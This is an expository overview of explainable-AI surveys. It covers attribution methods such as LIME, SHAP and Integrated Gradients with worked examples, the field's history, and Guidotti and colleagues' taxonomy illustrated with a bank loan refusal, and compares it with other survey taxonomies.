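# Surveys of explainable AI and the open problems they name for time series, sequence models and less common model families

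## What explanation methods do and why they are surveyed

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of methods that show people why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. Such a model might refuse a loan or flag a heart recording as abnormal without giving reasons. Researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods for explaining model outputs. Since 2018, dozens of survey articles have collected these methods, sorted them under competing schemes and listed what the field still lacks. The surveys cover images, text and tables more thoroughly than time series and the less common kinds of model.

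### Black boxes and three distinctions

A trained predictor is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns an output f(x), such as the probability of a class or tomorrow's electricity demand. Training sets the numbers inside f, called parameters, so that its outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples. After training, computing f(x) is only arithmetic that anyone with the parameters can repeat.

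Someone can repeat a model's arithmetic without learning why it produced a given output. In a linear model with five weights, the reason is easy to see because the largest product of weight and feature did most to raise the output. A neural network with several million weights has no comparable terms to read. A model is a black box if nobody can tell from its structure why it produced an output, or if its owner hides that structure. A lender's secret scoring formula may be very simple and still be a black box to the applicant, while a large neural network is a black box to everybody even if its weights are published.

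An explainer is the algorithm that produces an explanation of a model. Nearly every survey sorts explanations and explainers by three distinctions.

An ante-hoc explanation comes from a model built to be understood, such as a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from an explainer that runs on a model already trained. A decision tree can provide either kind, depending on how it is used. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) leaves out decision trees that make the predictions themselves but includes trees that serve as surrogates, which are simple models trained to imitate a black box. The term "XAI" does not always cover both kinds of explanation. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the state of the field, reserves it for post-hoc methods and calls the rest interpretable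 models.

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. A doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a particular recording needs a local explanation, while a regulator who wants to know whether the model generally relies on patients' age needs a global one. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that strongly affects the model's outputs across the population may have played no part in a particular case.

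A model-agnostic explainer needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including a proprietary one whose internals are hidden. A model-specific explainer uses the internals of one model family, a class of models with the same architecture or learning principle. It applies to fewer models but is usually faster.

### Four ways to score a feature

The most widely used explanations are attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. Four attribution methods recur in the surveys. All four are post-hoc and local, and a very small model is enough to show how they differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, and take the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. Each method needs a way to represent a feature's absence. This example uses a baseline of zero, so the output with both features absent is 0.

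Occlusion is the simplest. Remove one feature, run the model again, and record the drop:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the baseline value in place of xᵢ)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". They took this as evidence that the network was locating the dog and not just using the background.

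On the product, removing either x₁ or x₂ takes the output from 6 to 0. Occlusion scores each feature by how much the output drops when it is removed, so each scores 6 and the scores add up to 12, twice the output. The scores can also add up to too little. If the model returns the larger of two features and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the output is 1.

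LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the single removal with many. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by cutting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. LIME switches random selections of these parts off, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear surrogate to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The surrogate g is the one that minimises

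Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which of its parts are on. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and σ controls how fast. The weights of g are the explanation, and the term Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of parts that can have a non-zero weight.

An explanation can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

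The method's weakness is that it does not specify how to weight cases by how "close" they are to the original. The two features of the product can be switched on and off in four combinations, and the output is 6 with both on and 0 otherwise. If all four cases count equally, the best linear fit gives 3 to each feature. If the original counts 1, a case with one feature off counts ½ and the case with both off counts ¼, the fit gives 4 to each. The surrogate also need not match the model at the input it explains. With the second weighting, it returns 5⅓ there instead of 6. In practice, random sampling adds further variation between runs. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME the lowest mark for stability, 1 out of 5, though their marks are expert judgements that only rank the methods against each other.

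Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. In the explanation of models the features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials look worse than they are. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all orders: that is φᵢ. For the product there are two orders. If x₁ arrives first it adds nothing, because 2 × 0 = 0, and x₂ then adds 6. In the other order the roles swap. Each feature averages 3, and the scores add up to the output.

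The snag is the number of sets. Twenty features already give more than a million. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the approach practical under the name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same additive form, g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, and that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula:

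π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of features switched on and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when everything is on or everything is off, which forces the surrogate to match the model in those two cases. On the product this gives 3 and 3, with no distance left to choose. The resulting explainer, Kernel SHAP, is model-agnostic and works from a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee added faster model-specific versions. For a linear model whose features are independent the score is simply the weight times the feature's distance from its average.

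Lundberg and Lee also claimed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output (local accuracy), absent features get nothing (missingness), and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises (consistency). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. The model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and the features are always introduced one at a time in the same order. The last feature gets the whole output and the others get nothing, yet all three properties hold. Symmetry, which requires equal credit for features with equal roles, would rule this scheme out. Lundberg and Lee had dropped it as redundant, and restoring it easily closes the gap.

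Computing v(S) is a harder problem, because a model with n inputs cannot simply run on fewer. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the effect. For Shapley values, *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular ways to remove a feature: replacing it with a fixed reference value (baseline), averaging over the values it takes in the data (marginal), or averaging only over values that are plausible given the remaining features (conditional). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional average, but usually approximated it by treating features as independent.

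The choice can greatly change the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that returns y² and ignores its other feature, x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is 2.5. The input to explain is a very rare case with x = 5 and y = 5, where the output is 25. Knowing that x = 5 is enough to identify this case, so the average output conditional on x alone is 25. Conditional Shapley values therefore split the difference of 22.5 evenly between the two features, giving 11.25 to x even though the model ignores it. If x were a forbidden feature, an auditor relying on these values would wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

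Covert and colleagues defend the conditional average, arguing that only it respects the axioms of probability and that it lets the scores measure the information each feature carries. *InstaSHAP* cites work showing that baseline and marginal removal overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard but notes that the distribution it needs is typically unknown. The two approaches seem to measure different things, as baseline scores describe the function f, while conditional scores describe f together with the data around it. The baseline version is better for the auditor's purpose, whatever its other faults.

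Integrated Gradients takes a different route and removes nothing outright. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. Gradients at the input alone make poor scores, because a model's output may have levelled off there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the entire output. Their remedy is to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

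IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the product, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α along the line. Its integral is 3/2, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 2α, its integral is 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

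Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here because the function is a product. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the two methods coincide only when the function is the sum of a multilinear function, in which no variable appears to a power above one, and functions of single variables. They differ, for example, when the function returns the smaller of two features. At the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because that feature is the smaller all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give ½ to each, because both features must be present before the output rises. Sundararajan and colleagues, who recommend Integrated Gradients, call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

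Explanation methods can be compared more objectively by how much computation they need. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, Shapley values take 10,000 runs of the model for each order in which the pixels are added, and they average over many orders. Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calls. But because it needs gradients, it is model-specific. It suits neural networks but does not apply to models built from decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

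### Time series and model families

A time series is an ordered list of measurements. A univariate series x = (x₁, …, x_T) has one channel, meaning one measured quantity, and T time points. A multivariate series has several channels, with one value per channel at each time point. A twelve-lead electrocardiogram, for example, has twelve channels. A subsequence is a stretch of consecutive time points, such as a single heartbeat.

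The order of values matters in a time series, unlike the order of columns in a table of loans. Shuffling the time points of a heartbeat recording, for example, would destroy the pattern of the heartbeat. A method like LIME or SHAP can nonetheless treat every value at every time point as a separate feature, which gives 60,000 features for a ten-second, twelve-lead electrocardiogram with 500 measurements per lead each second.

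The model families that recur in the literature are these:

- Linear and logistic regression compute a weighted sum of the features.
- Decision trees and rule lists apply a chain of if-then tests.
- Nearest-neighbour models copy the answer of the most similar stored examples.
- Bayesian networks combine probabilities along stated dependencies between variables.
- Tree ensembles add up or average the outputs of many decision trees.
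- Support vector machines separate two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.
- Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across an image or a series.
- Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward.
- Transformers combine information from all positions in a sequence, using learned weights called attention.
- State-space models also carry a memory forward, but update it by equations borrowed from control theory.
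- Graph neural networks pass information along the links of a network, such as the bonds of a molecule.
- Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and reward which action to take.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey for industry, treats the first four families as transparent and in no need of post-hoc explanation. It classes tree ensembles, support vector machines and multi-layer neural networks as models that do need it. The line between the two groups is blurry, as the survey notes, because no one can follow a rule list with thousands of rules.

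### From expert systems to surveys of surveys

The idea of explainable AI is older than the term. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a survey of surveys, follows earlier work in tracing it to John McCarthy, who in 1958 proposed programs that would reason in a formal language a person could follow and correct. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s came close to that. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could easily list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written them. But writing the rules was difficult because much of what experts know is implicit, and expert systems fell out of favour in the 1990s. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so they have no written rules to list as an explanation.

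Schwalbe and Finzel credit the first use of the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper on military simulation, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso. It describes an explanation system for Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training program, and cites medical expert systems as precedent. Related work by Lane, Core and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, let trainees question simulated units about their actions in an exercise, but none of this work had much to do with explaining how a trained network works internally.

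That meaning became dominant in the 2010s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, popularised the abbreviation XAI with a programme that aimed to produce models people can understand, without much loss of performance, and explanations suited to their users. In May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Lawyers disagreed about how far its clauses on automated decisions create a right to an explanation, but the possibility prompted companies and researchers to start work on explanations. The EU's later AI Act is more explicit. Its Article 86, as Sovrano and colleagues explain, requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to help make decisions to give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

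*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists nine prominent surveys of explainable AI from 2018 to 2024, four of them from 2018. Schwalbe and Finzel, writing in the middle of that period, already had more than fifty surveys to review.

The most obvious reason there are so many surveys is that they help people find a method, and people evidently need the help. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques for it. When asked why they chose a method, 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity, and only 29% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small. It is also probably tilted towards people who like these tools, which makes their haphazard choices more striking.

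However, a single survey is of limited use for finding explanation methods. Sovrano and colleagues pooled 30 surveys published since 2022 that together covered over 100 algorithms. A few methods, including LIME and SHAP, appeared in many of the surveys, but about 82% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than five. The search focused on methods that work across model classes, so explainers built for a single model family may well be even harder to find.

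Surveys also try to standardize terms, with mixed success. Faithfulness means how well an explanation matches what the model does. Other authors call it correctness or fidelity, though "fidelity" fits best when comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's. "Explanator" is more confusing, because Schwalbe and Finzel use it for the component that provides explanations, while others use it for the form an explanation takes.

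The remaining use of surveys is to show gaps. Schwalbe and Finzel hope that their scheme will point researchers to combinations of traits that nobody has tried. But the field does not obviously need more methods just to fill in untried combinations. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. (The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot-checked answers, so these figures are rough.) A new method is more reasonable where a combination is untried because no existing method fits the data or the model. A survey can show such a gap only if its scheme includes the relevant trait. Sorting methods only into local and global would not reveal that time series are missing.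 *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) also records the kind of data and the kind of model that each method handles.

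## A classification by the problem to be solved

Guidotti and colleagues meant their survey to help researchers find methods that fit their problem, the form of explanation they want, the kind of black box and the kind of data. The survey classifies methods first by problem. For example, a bank might use a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to decide on loans from a table of applicants' details, and refuse a 22-year-old with no job and no car who asked for 10,000. The bank may have to explain this refusal to the applicant, or explain the whole forest to a regulator, and the two tasks need different methods.

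### Four problems

Let b be the black box and b(x) its decision on a record x, such as a loan application. Let X be a set of records, and let c be an interpretable predictor, one whose steps a person can follow.

Model explanation covers the logic of the whole black box:

c_g = f(b, X) and E = ε_g(c_g, X)

A process f takes the black box b and some records and produces an interpretable predictor c_g that imitates b everywhere. The explanation logic ε_g then turns c_g into the explanation E. This second step is often trivial, because a small tree is already the explanation, but it could also condense the tree into a list of feature importances. The typical method approximates the black box with a single tree. Craven and Shavlik were the first to do this for neural networks, in 1996, with an algorithm called Trepan. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom, because every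 split divides the records. Trepan can query the network for the labels of as many extra records as it needs, so it has plenty of data for even the lowest splits.

Outcome explanation covers a single decision:

c_l = f(b, x) and e = ε_l(c_l, x)

The input is now one record x, and the local model c_l only has to approximate the black box b near x. In LIME, a typical example, c_l is a weighted linear surrogate, and the explanation e is the list of the surrogate's coefficients.

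Inspection, which the preprint calls "black box inspection" and the journal article "model inspection", involves no interpretable predictor:

r = f(b, X)

Here r is a picture or a text that shows some property of b, such as its sensitivity to one feature. A typical method is the partial dependence plot. It sets feature j to the same value v in every record, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values of v:

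PD_j(v) = (1/|X|) × Σ b(x with v in place of x_j)

The bank could use it to plot the predicted risk of default against age. But averaging can hide a feature's effect. If b(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, and x₂ is −1 in half the records and 1 in the other half, the plot for x₁ is a flat line at zero even though x₁ affects every output. Goldstein and colleagues' individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each record.

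Transparent box design starts without a black box:

c = L(D), where D = {X, Ŷ}

A learner L takes training records X with their true outcomes Ŷ and returns a predictor that is interpretable in itself. The predictor is typically a set of if-then rules. Wang and Rudin's falling rule lists, for example, order these rules by risk, so a loan officer would read the rule for the riskiest applicants first.

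Model explanation is global and post-hoc, outcome explanation is local and post-hoc, and transparent box design is ante-hoc. The scheme therefore adds only inspection to the usual distinctions.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The same tree-learning algorithm can serve for model explanation and for transparent box design. If the bank trains a tree on the forest's decisions, the tree describes the forest. If it trains the tree on actual repayments, the tree describes borrowers. Guidotti and colleagues accordingly score an interpretable predictor in two ways:

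accuracy = share of test records where c(x) = ŷ

fidelity = share of test records where c(x) = b(x)

Suppose the bank tests its forest on ten past loans, predicting for each whether the borrower repaid. The forest is wrong about loans 9 and 10. The bank then compares three small trees with it:

| Predictor | Wrong about loans | Accuracy | Disagrees with the forest about loans | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
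| Forest | 9, 10 | 80% | – | – |
| Tree A | 10 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Tree B | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 1 | 90% |
| Tree C | 1, 2 | 80% | 1, 2, 9, 10 | 60% |

Trees A and B imitate the forest equally well, although A predicts repayment much better. Tree C is as accurate as the forest but explains it badly, because it makes different mistakes. With two classes, two predictors that are each 80% accurate can agree on between 60% and 100% of the records.

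A surrogate with high fidelity can also fail to explain the decisions that matter. If the bank refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has a fidelity of 95% but cannot explain a single refusal. Guidotti and colleagues mention that fidelity extends easily to finer measures such as recall. Here, recall would be the share of the forest's refusals that the surrogate reproduces, which is zero.

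In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, to train some models to imitate the company's risk scores and others to predict which borrowers defaulted. Replacing a linear model with a more flexible one cut the typical imitation error from 3.27 to 2.60 on a scale from 2 to 36, but did not improve the prediction of defaults.

### Explanators, black boxes and data

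Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues group methods by "explanator", their word for the form an explanation takes. They distinguish eight:

| Explanator | What the user receives | Problems under which the survey lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A tree of tests that end in decisions | All four |
| Decision rules | If-then statements | Model explanation, outcome explanation, transparent design |
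| Feature importance | A weight for each feature | Model explanation, outcome explanation |
| Saliency mask | The decisive parts of an image or text, highlighted | Outcome explanation, inspection |
| Sensitivity analysis | A measure of how the output varies with the inputs | Inspection |
| Partial dependence plot | A curve of the average output against a feature | Inspection |
| Activation maximisation | An input that strongly activates a chosen neuron | Inspection |
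| Prototypes | Representative examples | Transparent design |

Instead of activation maximisation, the preprint has "neurons activation", a broader label for observing which neurons respond to which inputs. Prototypes need the most careful selection. Bien and Tibshirani pick as few as possible, such that every record has a nearby prototype of its own class and no nearby prototype of another class. Kim and colleagues add "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly.

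The third dimension is the type of black box: neural networks, deep neural networks, tree ensembles, support vector machines and other non-linear models, plus an "agnostic" label for methods designed for any model. The fourth is the type of data, which is nearly always tables, images or text. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) later reorganized the scheme around data type.

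A reader who searches only by type of black box will miss methods that also work on other types. Trepan appears under neural networks because Craven and Shavlik built it for them, but it only queries the network and never uses its internals, so it would work just as well on the bank's forest. Guidotti and colleagues record this in a separate column called "General".

### Explaining one refusal

The bank's task is outcome explanation for a tree ensemble on tabular data. Guidotti and colleagues list 22 methods for this problem, but none is specific to tree ensembles, which leaves the seven agnostic methods. The bank can choose among these by explanator. LIME would give the applicant a list of weights. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, would give a rule under which the decision almost always stays the same, whatever the applicant's other details.

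Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use a refusal just like this one to illustrate a third option, LORE. It starts by generating artificial applicants who resemble the real one, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines records and keeps the most suitable. The algorithm looks for equal numbers of neighbours with the same decision and with the opposite one, so that the sample covers both sides of the boundary. LORE then fits a decision tree to these neighbours and reads off the path that the real applicant follows:

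age ≤ 25, job = none, amount > 5k → deny

It also looks for paths to the opposite decision that need the fewest changes:

age > 25, amount ≤ 5k → grant

job = clerk, car = yes → grant

These two rules are counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. They are probably more useful to the applicant than a list of weights, although the applicant cannot choose to be 26. The survey rates LORE above both LIME and Anchors, but the same research group wrote the survey and invented LORE.

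A bank that searched under outcome explanation would also miss a method that would suit it very well. Tolomei and colleagues (2017) trace the paths through a random forest to find changes to an input that would turn a negative prediction into a positive one. The method is specific to tree ensembles and addresses the question a refused applicant is most likely to ask. Guidotti and colleagues file it under model explanation, with feature importance as the explanator, because it also shows which features are most helpful for changing outcomes.

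### Methods that fit two problems or none

Other methods are just as hard to place. Guidotti and colleagues list three of them under two problems each. The Measure of Feature Importance appears under model explanation and outcome explanation, while VisualBackProp and a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, both for image networks, appear under outcome explanation and inspection. Each of the four problems also has a remainder group for methods that match none of the main explanators or techniques. Between the preprint and the journal article, Guidotti and colleagues moved some methods out of transparent box design. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's game-theoretic method, a forerunner of SHAP, went to outcome explanation, and a technique for reconstructing images from a network's internal representations went to inspection.

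The boundary between outcome explanation and inspection seems the weakest. Guidotti and colleagues file Integrated Gradients under inspection and LIME under outcome explanation, even though both score the features behind one output. The difficulty comes from the definition of outcome explanation, which requires an interpretable local predictor c_l. Of the 22 methods listed under outcome explanation, 12 return saliency masks. Guidotti and colleagues treat the mask as the predictor, but a mask only highlights part of one input and cannot predict anything for another. Under a strict reading of the definition, most of these methods would move to inspection.

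The definition of model explanation, by contrast, is too broad. The preprint requires c_g to be able to mimic b, but the journal article states this condition only in the text around the formal definition. Under the journal's formal definition alone, a one-line rule that refuses everybody would count as an explanation of the bank's forest, as long as someone derived it from the forest in some way.

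### Classification, free queries and known features

Guidotti and colleagues present all four problems as classification. They allow the output to be continuous, but their fidelity score counts exact matches. If a black box forecasts an electricity demand of 101.3 and its surrogate forecasts 101.2, that counts as a mismatch. A regression model needs a measure of distance instead, such as the imitation error that Tan and colleagues used for risk scores.

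Most of the methods also need to query the black box freely, and all of them need to know which features it uses. LORE, for example, may have to query the bank's forest about many made-up applicants, which is easy for the bank but usually impossible for an outsider. Guidotti and colleagues name two harder cases, one where the investigator has only a fixed set of past decisions and one where the investigator knows only some of the features. They set both aside because they found too little literature on them.

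Tan and colleagues had already worked on both. Their method needs only a dataset with the black box's scores and the true outcomes. They train one transparent model to imitate the scores and a second, of the same type, to predict the outcomes. Both models are sums of separate curves, mostly one for each feature, so an auditor can subtract one model's curves from the other's to see where the scores differ from the true outcomes. They checked the method on a Chicago Police risk score, using data with 16 features. The police said the score used eight of them, and the imitating model gave weight to all eight and to no others.

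The method worked less well on COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. No imitating model, however flexible, had a typical error below 2 points on the ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected missing features and devised a test for them. If the black box uses a feature that helps predict the outcome but is absent from the data, both transparent models should make errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other risk scores. The COMPAS correlation is small but hard to dismiss, because a shortage of data does not explain the poor imitation. Adding 3,000 people to the training data only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98. The test can show an auditor that the explanation is incomplete, but it cannot identify the missing features.

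### Open questions

According to Guidotti and colleagues, one of the most important open problems is that researchers do not agree on what an explanation is. Some offer rules, while others offer decision trees or prototypes. The survey calls for a common formalism that would state which properties an explanation must have, such as soundness, completeness, compactness and comprehensibility. Its own definitions do not provide one. The definitions of model explanation and outcome explanation require the explanation to belong to a "human-interpretable domain" but give no way to tell whether it does.

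There is also no good measure of comprehensibility. Researchers usually rely on crude counts instead, such as the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a rule. Models with the same count can require different amounts of reading, even from one case to the next. In an ordered list of 20 rules, an applicant who matches the first rule needs to read only that one, while an applicant who matches the last must also check that the other 19 do not apply. A proper measure would also have to account for the reader's expertise and available time.

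Later work on tree ensembles shows why such a measure matters. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives an algorithm that turns a random forest into the smallest single tree that makes exactly the same decisions, so its fidelity is perfect. But *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that this tree can be as deep as all the trees in the forest combined, so 100 trees of depth six could produce a tree with 600 levels. Many of the tree's regions do nothing to improve classification, and in experiments on six datasets, pruning greatly simplified the trees without making their predictions worse. But a pruned tree no longer has guaranteed fidelity, and without a measure of comprehensibility, the bank has no principled way to decide how much fidelity to give up for a smaller tree.

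Another open question is how to explain decisions that depend on latent features. For example, a black box might link an applicant's form to other data that the applicant never sees. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that when a latent feature can be inferred from visible inputs, an explainer could attribute its contribution to those inputs. This would not help with information that the visible inputs do not contain.

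The preprint also lists recommender systems, where Guidotti and colleagues want every suggestion to a customer to come with reasons. The journal article drops this from its conclusion and refers readers to a survey of explanations for recommendations. Both versions end with the idea that predictors might learn directly from explanations. Their one example is a software agent by Krening and colleagues that learned to play Mario Bros. from explanations instead of logs of earlier play.

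## How other surveys sort the same methods

Guidotti and colleagues sort explanation methods by the user's problem. Other surveys cover many of the same methods but sort them by what they explain, how they work or what the user receives. Two examples are enough to show where these schemes agree and where they conflict. The first is LIME, with its local linear surrogate. The second is a recurrent classifier with built-in attention. At each step t, this classifier computes a summary hₜ of the sequence so far, and it bases its decision on a weighted sum of the summaries:

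c = Σ αₜ × hₜ, where αₜ ≥ 0 and Σ αₜ = 1

The network computes new attention weights αₜ for every input. A large weight on one step suggests that the classifier relied on that step, so the user gets a kind of explanation without running a separate explainer.

### Processing and representation

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, sort explanations of deep neural networks into three classes by what they describe. Explanations of processing show why a particular input leads to a particular output, much as an execution trace shows the steps a program took. Explanations of representation describe what information the network contains, like a description of a program's data structures. The third class is explanation-producing systems, which are networks designed to be easier to interpret.

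Explaining a network's processing requires drastic simplification because there is so much of it. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one image. One option is to imitate the network with a simpler surrogate, which Gilpin and colleagues call a "proxy model". They put LIME in this group. The other option is to highlight the small part of the computation that matters most, as occlusion does. There are fewer representations to explain, because ResNet organises its operations into about 100 layers. Researchers can study a whole layer, a single unit or a direction that combines several units. Network dissection, for example, tests whether single units respond to labelled concepts such as a texture or a part of an object.

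The explanation-producing class overlaps with the other two. It includes attention networks, whose weights show something about their processing; networks with disentangled representations, where each dimension stands for one meaningful property; and networks that write a "because" sentence for each answer. Some networks in this last group write the sentence only after making the decision, so it may justify the answer without describing how the network reached it. Gilpin and colleagues also list "human evaluation" in this class, although it is a way to test explanations, not a type of system.

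The scheme is most useful for choosing a test. A proxy model makes predictions, so researchers can compare them with the network's. Explanations of representation need a different test, as with concept activation vectors, which are directions inside a network that correspond to human concepts. To check them, researchers trained several versions of a network on images with the class name printed on top, and varied how often the printed name was correct. The vector for printed text should matter only in the networks that relied on the text. Explanation-producing systems are the hardest to test because the same network produces both the explanation and the decision. If the explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie in either one.

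### Transparent models and their audience

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, start with a different division. They ask whether people can understand a model by itself or need a post-hoc method. They distinguish three levels of transparency, each of which includes the levels below it:

- A person can work through a simulatable model as a whole.
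- A person can understand every input, parameter and calculation of a decomposable model, though perhaps not all of them together.
- An algorithmically transparent model is one whose behaviour people can analyse mathematically.

A small decision tree meets all three conditions. As the tree grows, it first stops being simulatable, and with complicated enough features it also stops being decomposable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks as meeting none of the conditions.

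Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also define explainable AI in terms of its audience, as AI that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Linear and logistic regression are transparent to a statistician, but other readers may still need post-hoc help, mainly pictures. The wording of an explanation also matters. In one study they cite, users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given natural frequencies such as "3 out of 100". Their taxonomy has no branch for audiences, but a separate table matches audiences with nine goals. Fairness, for example, is matched with regulators and the people affected by a decision.

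Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list six kinds of post-hoc technique: text explanations, visualisations, local explanations, explanations by example, simplification and feature relevance. These categories can overlap because they describe different things. "Local" describes the range of an explanation, "visualisation" its form and "simplification" the way an explainer produces it. LIME is both local and a simplification, so they file it under both.

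The recurrent classifier is harder to place. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss one example, RETAIN, which uses two levels of attention to detect influential past patterns. They put it in their chapter on post-hoc techniques, among recurrent networks that researchers modified to give insight into their decisions. But they define post-hoc techniques as methods for already-developed models, and RETAIN learns its attention as part of the model. They probably put it there because their chapter on transparent models covers only six classical families, which leaves every neural network in the post-hoc chapter.

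Barredo Arrieta and colleagues offer a second taxonomy, for deep learning alone, which extends Gilpin and colleagues' three classes. It puts LIME under processing, as a "linear proxy model". It also groups some methods that the first taxonomy separates. For example, feature relevance methods for convolutional and recurrent networks are on different branches in the first taxonomy but share a single class, salience mapping, in the second. Some other methods that the first taxonomy keeps together are split in the second.

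The surveys disagree about which model families are transparent. Schwalbe and Finzel count support vector machines as inherently transparent if the kernel, the function that compares two examples, is not too complex. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider them even more opaque than tree ensembles. Both can be right about different support vector machines. A linear one computes a weighted sum of features, much like logistic regression, while one with a complicated kernel gives the reader no such weights.

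### How the explainer works

Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey is one of the broadest early surveys. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, it reviews 381 papers and covers evaluation and human factors as well as methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, by Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, credits it with two familiar distinctions, intrinsic (or ante-hoc) versus post-hoc and model-specific versus model-agnostic. LIME is post-hoc and model-agnostic under this scheme, and the recurrent classifier is presumably intrinsic and model-specific.

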